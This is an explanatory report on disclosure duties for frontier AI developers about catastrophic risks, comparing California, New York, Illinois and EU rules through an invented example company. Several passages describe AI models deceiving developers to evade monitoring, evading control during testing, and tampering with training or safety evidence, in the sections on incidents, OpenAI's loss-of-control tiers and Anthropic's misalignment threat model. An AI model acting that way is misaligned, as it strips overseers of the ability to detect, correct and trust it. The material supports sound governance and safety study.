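# What frontier AI developers should be required to disclose about worst-case scenarios

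## What can a developer disclose about a worst case?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test whether a new model could help someone cause a disaster or cause one on its own, and they publish part of what they find. California and the European Union have begun to require some of this. How far the requirements should go is an open question. Calling for "more transparency" does little to answer it, because a company can describe the kind of disaster it fears without saying how likely it is, or publish every test score without saying who decided that the scores were good enough.

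### The terms

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Computing power is easy to measure, but in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

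The same statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Not all companies use the term this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages its most serious risks, uses "catastrophic" for the gravest harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A blackout that killed 200 people could meet the Californian definition but fall well short of Anthropic's.

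A worst-case scenario describes a course of events that ends in harm on this scale. A threat model of that scenario specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI model adds at each step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and describes threat models as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the same activity "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" already has a different meaning in cybersecurity.

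A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer considers a model riskier and in need of stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain such thresholds. A developer could also limit the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think such limits are better founded in principle but much harder to evaluate reliably, and they recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

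Developers spread this material over several documents. A frontier framework describes in general how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A system card accompanies a particular model and covers its tests and safeguards. A risk report gathers the evidence on the company's current level of risk across its models; Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months, whether or not it coincides with a release. A safety case is mainly an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them.

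### Eight levels of detail

Suppose a developer, Calder, is about to release a model, Calder-3, that could help someone attack an electricity grid. The table lists eight levels of detail at which Calder could disclose this. Calder, its model and all figures about them are invented.

| Level | What the developer discloses | Calder's version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The category of harm | Calder-3 could contribute to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. |
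| 2 | An outline scenario | A criminal group uses the model to cut the power to a region in winter. Some 400,000 households go without electricity for six days. |
| 3 | The full threat model | The group has five to ten members with general computing skills and no experience of power grids. The attack has five stages. At two of them the group would today have to recruit a specialist, and Calder-3 could take the specialist's place. An annex describes each stage and how far people direct the model during it. |
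| 4 | The capability threshold | The model succeeds in at least half of its attempts at simulated tasks that take an experienced specialist 40 hours. |
| 5 | The test results against it | Calder's own team recorded 92 successes in 200 attempts (46%). An outside evaluator with more time recorded 114 in 200 (57%). |
| 6 | The estimated probability and severity | Without safeguards, the model would raise the yearly chance of such an attack from 0.3% to 0.9%. The central estimate of the harm is 200 deaths and $2 billion in damage. |
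| 7 | The safeguards and their known weaknesses | Calder checks the identity of users who want advanced security features, and a filter blocks harmful requests. The filter stopped 97% of plain requests, but only 81% of those from skilled testers who had two weeks to get round it. It does nothing if somebody steals the model. |
| 8 | The residual risk, and who accepted it | An added risk of about 0.1 percentage points a year remains. The chief executive accepted it, over a written objection from the head of security. |

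The levels run from the general to the specific, but a developer can skip some of them. Calder could publish its threshold without a threat model, and readers would have no way to tell why the threshold is 40 hours rather than 10 or 100. Levels 3 and 7 contain most of what an attacker might want, and level 8 contains almost nothing useful to an attacker, so the danger of publication does not rise steadily down the table.

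The step from level 2 to level 3 can determine whether a law covers the scenario. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its provision on expert help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 200 deaths therefore seem to fall outside the definition if Calder's criminals direct the model stage by stage, but they fall inside it if the criminals give the model a goal and leave it to run. The outline scenario is the same in both cases. Coverage also depends on what the model adds, because the statute excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The European Commission's code is broader on human oversight, because its category of cyber offence includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, whether or not a person directs the model.

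A threshold is only as informative as it is measurable. "Significantly helps an attacker" leaves the developer to decide, after seeing the results, whether the model has got there. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows the alternative: a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. (METR offers this as an illustration and does not recommend the number.)

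Even a measurable threshold needs to be accompanied by level 5, because a score depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's abilities. Calder's two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the company had disclosed only that its own tests put the model below the threshold, the statement would have been true but would have misled readers. Developers that sign the European Commission's code agree to describe to the regulator how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. They also give the regulator at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.

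Most developers have the least to offer at Level 6. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies seemed to focus on whether a model could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that was. They also judged the available estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Other industries do use numbers. Koessler and colleagues note that American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An estimate can take many forms, though, and the European code accepts a single word such as "moderate". Calder's figures, unlike that word, can be used to calculate expected deaths. The model without safeguards adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill about 200 people, which comes to 1.2 expected deaths a year (0.006 × 200). Developers still have to report probability and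 severity separately, because a faulty appliance that killed one person in most years would have much the same expected toll but require different preparation.

A reader can use levels 6 and 7 to check level 8. If the added risk falls roughly in proportion to the share of harmful requests that the filter stops, the 81% figure leaves 0.6 × 0.19, or about 0.11 percentage points, which is close to what Calder reports. The 97% figure would have left about 0.02. So Calder deserves credit for basing its residual risk on the harder test, but it apparently left out the possibility of theft, which it should have included.

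As Koessler and colleagues point out, any company that deploys a model accepts some risk, and it does so on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Developers should therefore disclose who made the decision as well as what they decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The board and a separate trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers.

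### Who receives it

A developer can disclose more to some recipients than to others, and six kinds of recipient matter here. The public includes customers, journalists and the people who run power grids. A regulator can demand more information and, where the law allows, impose penalties. An auditor examines the company's records to check whether it kept its commitments. Outside researchers can rerun tests or find flaws in the reasoning. Investors decide what the company is worth and whether to fund it. Of the six, only staff can compare a document with what they see at work.

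Anthropic's policy provides for several versions of the same risk report. The public gets a redacted version, all staff with regular clearance get one with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees get the whole text. When the company brings in external reviewers, it removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests a similar split for security measures, in which a company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which security level it has reached and how.

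### What the disclosure is for

Whether a recipient should get a given level of disclosure depends on what they are supposed to do with it. Disclosure about worst cases has four main purposes: to inform choices, to let outsiders check the developer's work, to make the developer's promises enforceable, and to prepare emergency services.

A grid operator deciding whether to bring forward an expensive security upgrade needs levels 2, 6 and 8: what might happen, how likely it is and how much of the risk Calder has not removed. So do an investor, a legislator and a hospital considering buying Calder's products. Few of them could use a success rate on 40-hour tasks, but they do need figures they can compare with a competitor's. They cannot compare "moderate" from one company with "0.1 percentage points" from another.

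Checking the assessment requires nearly the opposite selection. To judge whether Calder's simulated tasks resemble the two stages at which the model replaces a specialist, a researcher has to see the threat model, the threshold and the test results together. Judging the filter requires details of how testers got round it. Levels 3, 4, 5 and 7 give the basis for the conclusions being checked, which are levels 6 and 8. Anthropic's policy contains a useful test of whether a published version gives enough detail for this. Under the policy, a report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public text could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. However, detail alone does not verify the company's claims. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the policy,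 but notes that they still rest largely on what the company reports about itself.

Nobody can enforce a promise that no later fact could contradict, such as "Calder will strengthen its safeguards as its models improve." If Calder instead promises that it "will not release a model that passes the 40-hour threshold until its filter stops 80% of skilled attempts," a regulator or a court could establish that it had broken its word. Enforcement requires level 4 and the safeguards in level 7 before the tests, level 5 afterwards to show whether the condition applied, and level 8 to identify who answers for the decision. Belfield argues that if a company states before training who will test the model and with what support, others can check at release whether it followed through. The probability estimate helps little with enforcement, because a year without a blackout neither confirms nor refutes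 a risk of 0.1 percentage points.

Emergency planners care about consequences and time. If Calder's scenario has the power out for six days and the region's hospitals hold generator fuel for three, that gap is the most useful thing planners can learn from the assessment. They can find it by combining level 2 with what they know about their own hospitals. They would also want the severity estimate from level 6 and a few facts from level 3, such as how much warning an attack would give and how many regions it could strike at once. The threshold, the test scores and the stage-by-stage account of the attack would not help them. They need the information early, ideally before anyone has the model. Belfield argues that notice before training begins would let governments prepare their cybersecurity and police responses. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of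 one kind of assessment, on the risks from models in use inside the company, but the statute does not specify how detailed the summaries must be, so one could give only a threshold and a score.

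## What must frontier developers disclose by law?

Under California's SB 53, a company like Calder would have to publish its capability threshold and a summary of its test results. It could withhold the scenario, the probability estimate and the risk it decided to accept. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as the first American law of its kind, and New York and Illinois have copied most of its wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. The European Union's code extends much further down the eight levels, but the additional material goes to a regulator.

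### California

SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk from models it uses internally.

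Calder reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days from the change to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, Calder could therefore raise its threshold from 40 hours to 100, release a model the following week and justify the new threshold three weeks after that.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, listing basics such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part third-party evaluators played and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The statute does not define "summary", so Calder could probably comply by stating in two sentences that it tested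 the model on simulated tasks and that the model stayed below the threshold.

A separate ban on misleading statements might stop Calder from leaving out the outside evaluator's 57%. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General could argue that Calder told a half-truth, and Calder could reply that it honestly thought its own tests were better. The outcome would then depend largely on what Calder's staff wrote down at the time.

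The transparency report is required only for models above the 10^26 threshold, so a developer that reaches the same ability with less computation doesn't have to publish one for that model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More efficient training would reduce those numbers without making the models any safer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the Legislature has to enact them. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that let the Attorney General make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

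SB 53 requires developers to send two kinds of confidential document to the Office of Emergency Services, and exempts both from the state's public records law. Large developers send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, the Office gives the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

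The law defines an incident more narrowly than the name suggests. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If somebody stole Calder-3, the company would not have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

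Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But no provision requires them to give it to officials routinely, so nobody outside the company regularly checks whether a redaction was necessary.

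Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a framework or for breaking its own, and a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

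### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the Governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which was enacted on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with text that closely resembles California's law. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are therefore unreliable. For example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the final law does neither. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes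 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The final version of New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and differs from California's in a few important ways. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the current text of the main section, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives an enforcer grounds to challenge a vague threshold. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

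The biggest difference may be that the New York State Assembly's text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. New York could therefore try to require outline scenarios or fuller test results by regulation, without a new statute.

Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure under its freedom of information law. The exemption also covers any report that the office passes to another government body. However, it refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have kept California's cross-reference after moving the duty, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference text for insurers,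 repeats the error. Someone who requests the documents could try to exploit it, but a court would probably apply the exemption anyway because the intention is clear enough.

Illinois became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and the audits become mandatory only in 2028. From then on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published, if necessary on the company's premises and without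 taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports. That section includes the duty to follow the framework and the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who found Calder's missing 57% would have good reason to report it. The audit does not cover whether 40 hours is a sensible threshold. The state sees less than the auditor because it is entitled only to a redacted report.

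### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

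The code covers, in some form, every level in Calder's table. A signatory develops scenarios for each systemic risk, models how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. For the main risks, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report with the modelling results, all relevant test results and the limitations of the safeguards. The report also compares the risk with and without safeguards, explains in detail why the company considers the risk acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

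Calder would find this last item the hardest to write. It would have to tell the AI Office something like, "Our case for release no longer holds if outsiders get past the filter in more than 30% of attempts, or if anyone steals the model." No American statute requires such a statement, though it could be more useful to a regulator than most test scores.

Signatories can redact the version for the AI Office only on the basis of national security law. The public may get very little, because signatories need only publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The code is also stricter on theft. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model itself, even if no one was harmed.

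A regulator needs staff who can understand these disclosures. When the experts who chaired the drafting presented the final text, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or confidential | Framework and transparency report public, with redactions; incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential | As in California | As in California, plus a public audit report with redactions | Full framework and Model Report to the AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary |
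| Threat models | Not required | Not required | Not required | Scenarios and risk modelling; results to the AI Office |
| Thresholds | Public description of how the developer sets its own | The same, "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 | Measurable tiers that the developer sets and justifies to the AI Office |
| Test results | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | All relevant results, methods and samples to the AI Office; high-level account in the public summary |
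| Probability estimates | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required for the AI Office, but words such as "unlikely" suffice |
| Residual risk | Not required | Not required | Not required | Comparison with and without safeguards, and reasons for accepting the risk, to the AI Office |

No government in the table chooses the scenario. The European code comes closest, but it leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer. In banking, by contrast, the Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession each year and estimates how large banks would fare in it, so anyone can compare them. An equivalent for AI might require every developer to report what its model would add to the same hypothetical six-day regional blackout.

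Governments have not set a capability threshold or a maximum acceptable level of risk either. Calder could comply with all four regimes using a threshold of 40 hours, and a competitor could comply using one of 100 hours. Under the code, a company proceeds only if the risk is acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and must defend them to the AI Office.

### Is this too little?

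Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, no minimum standard, no agency that can update the rules and no power to act in an emergency. A company could comply by stating in its published framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they matter. If it found such a risk in a model already on the market, the law would not require it to act.

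SB 53 does require a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model must keep the promise. But the company can drop that promise by publishing a new framework, and a company that fears penalties has a reason to promise little. Illinois's audits and the New York office's power to add requirements have since addressed part of the complaint. The objections about standards and emergencies still apply to all three states.

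The argument for going more slowly comes from a group of researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Officials check the claims, and later laws can build on what they learn. Singer and colleagues do not consider the present law sufficient. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (Their circle is close to both sides of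 the law. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.)

A legislature that wanted to set a threshold in 2028 would need to know how models from different companies scored on comparable tasks, how hard the testers tried, and what the scores implied about harm. SB 53 guarantees only a summary from each company, about tests the company chose itself, and gives officials few means of verifying it. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but the statute does not let it demand the assessment behind a summary, and the Attorney General would have to rely on ordinary investigative powers. There is good reason to gather evidence before fixing a threshold in law, but that strategy depends on what the disclosures contain, which is an equally good reason to require more detailed disclosure now.

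### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable statute, and the White House has mostly worked to restrain the states. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Mondaq, a legal news service, said the order suggested several ways to challenge laws like RAISE, including through the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state duties stand unless Congress, a court or a valid federal rule displaces them. A separate order set up a voluntary regime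 for frontier models, and Crowell & Moring note that it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model under that regime.

OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025 also favoured a voluntary route. It proposed that developers work with the federal government to define evaluations, test models and exchange information, and that Washington streamline the requirements for frontier safety. Two months later, OpenAI asked the White House to shield participating companies from state AI laws. Under such a partnership, a national security agency might learn far more about Calder-3 than California does, but the grid operator and the hospital might learn less, because the company would exchange information with the government rather than with them.

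Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Like every pending bill, it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

All three states have prepared for a federal law. A developer can satisfy at least the duty to report incidents by following a designated federal standard that is equivalent or stricter. The Illinois act sets the strictest condition. It also requires the federal standard to mandate comparable independent audits, so a voluntary federal regime would not qualify.

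### Can a state compel a company to describe a risk?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can invoke this protection. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends largely on whether the law requires companies to state facts or opinions.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing information. Under this test, the government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Calder's 46% and 57%, the number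 of hours the testers worked, and the name of the executive who approved the release all look like information of this kind. But *Zauderer* was about an advertisement, and courts disagree on how far the test applies beyond advertising.

*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* shows how a rule requiring factual disclosure can fail in court. Congress wanted companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the resulting rule, some companies had to state, in a report and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015. It confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels and held that the phrase in any case made companies confess to moral responsibility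 for a war. The duties to investigate and file a report survived. A law that made Calder describe its model as "not found to be safe" would invite the same objection, even if the description were literally accurate. A duty to file the test results would be easier to defend.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) comes closer to SB 53. A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they enforced their policies on that content. California argued that it prescribed no definitions and only wanted transparency. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. It found the provisions probably unconstitutional because they compelled companies to express views on intensely debated subjects.

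A developer could similarly argue that SB 53 compels it to say what it considers catastrophic and how much risk it tolerates. The comparison is imperfect. The social media law concerned companies' judgments about other people's political speech, while SB 53 itself defines catastrophic risk and concerns the hazards of a company's own product, which governments have long required manufacturers to disclose. Still, under *X Corp.*, California cannot defend its framework requirement merely by pointing out that developers choose their own thresholds.

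A state has a weaker case for requiring a warning when the science behind it is contested. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a mandatory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators and scientific bodies that had studied the question disagreed with the agency whose finding California relied on. A mandatory warning that a model "could kill thousands of people" would have the same weakness for as long as experts dispute the risk.

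The litigation over California's climate disclosure laws shows the difference between the two kinds of speech most clearly. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. Business groups challenged both laws under the First Amendment. A trial judge declined to block either in August 2025, but that November the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal and let SB 253 proceed. The order gave no reasons and did not decide the case, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of the other decisions. Emissions resemble test results, because a company measures them and someone else can check, while a forecast of climate risk resembles level 6 of Calder's table.

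These cases suggest that a state can most safely require companies to disclose test results, methods, incidents and who made a decision. Its power to compel disclosure of a company's own thresholds is less certain, because thresholds are facts about the company's policy but also express a judgment about danger. A requirement to estimate probabilities would be harder to defend, and a requirement to adopt a characterisation written by the state would be harder still. Confidential filing may make a requirement easier to defend, because the company does not have to address the public, but *National Association of Manufacturers* also covered a statement in a report to a regulator.

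The wording of a disclosure law can make a risk estimate more like a fact or more like an opinion. If the law requires a developer to disclose any estimate its staff have already made, "our risk team put the yearly chance at 0.9%" is a fact about the company. A law that requires the developer to produce an estimate compels an opinion that the company may not hold. The first kind of law is more likely to survive a court challenge, but a developer could avoid it by never making an estimate.

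## What do developers publish about their worst cases?

OpenAI already makes estimates that such a law could cover. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and from losing control of a model. But it expresses the risk as one of three capability tiers, so the public learns roughly what a model can do and very little about how likely a disaster is. Most of what the industry publishes also covers capabilities more than the likelihood of disaster.

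### The documents

OpenAI wrote the new framework to serve as its frontier framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer document that the European code requires. The older Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks. That approach may define those risks differently, and it does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

OpenAI's new framework overlaps heavily with its older Preparedness Framework. Its top two CBRN tiers repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risk that METR quotes from the older document. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model needs robust safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. In the new framework's section on safety measures, OpenAI promises to match safeguards to capability but doesn't assign any to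 a particular tier. Since OpenAI names only the new document as its framework under SB 53, California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks may apply to the vaguer document.

Anthropic has made a similar split between its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with the statutes. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and the periodic risk reports. The latest, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and is 186 pages long. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have a single framework, discussed here in the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

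### Scenarios

All five companies name categories of harm, but few describe how the harm would happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways only in Meta's and xAI's.

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. Its first cyber outcome is the automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice, with every system patched and multi-factor authentication in place. For this outcome, Meta describes the scenario and gives examples of the model capabilities that would enable it. In one of its biological scenarios, a small cell of people with low or moderate skills learns enough to succeed at complex laboratory work. This amount of detail corresponds to level 2 of Calder's table and part of level 3. Readers learn who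 the attackers are and what they achieve, but not what the model contributes at each step.

OpenAI says it develops scenarios and threat models, but its framework contains only the categories and some short examples of what a model in each tier could do. A criminal gang attacking a power grid would probably fall under the second cyber tier, which concerns small organisations, but OpenAI does not describe a blackout or any other result of such an attack. It does explain that the upper CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

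Google DeepMind's framework covers the widest range of risks, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm but, on Stelling and colleagues' reading, does not publish those paths in concrete form.

Anthropic's Risk Report covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, points out that only the first has a formal structure. Misalignment is also the least familiar of the three. An AI system that does much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains its next models, or tamper with the evidence of their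 safety, irreversibly raising the chance of a later catastrophe.

Cyberattacks are missing from the three, although Anthropic tests for them. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names several cyber tests and reports that the two models have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". For an attack on a power grid, then, the public gets level 5 while the main policy offers no threshold to compare it with. (The compliance framework has to address cyberattacks, because the California statute does.)

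### Thresholds

OpenAI's three tiers for each category, in condensed form, are these:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
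| CBRN | Adds little to public information, or helps experts slightly | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests | Outperforms the best experts on most projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

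OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable, but they depend on words like "substantial" and "reasonably hardened". The company fixes test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached the next tier, but the tier descriptions do not include those scores, and OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". The second tier for loss of control is even harder to test for, because a model that can reliably evade detection could also hide that ability from its testers, so a clean result proves little. OpenAI concedes that its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

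A model reaches Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help "in reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold is close to a limit on risk, which Koessler and colleagues consider better founded than a limit on capability. But outsiders can't apply it without knowing the reference scenarios and the definition of "severe".

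Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios, which leaves it unclear whether a model still counts once a competitor has released an equally capable one. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies do, but it says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics. A regulator can do less with a precise threshold that a company is free to ignore than with a vaguer one that the company has promised to apply.

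Anthropic sets a specific threshold for novel weapons, with much of the definition in footnotes. To cross it, a model must be able to take the place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). The attackers are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed its thresholds.

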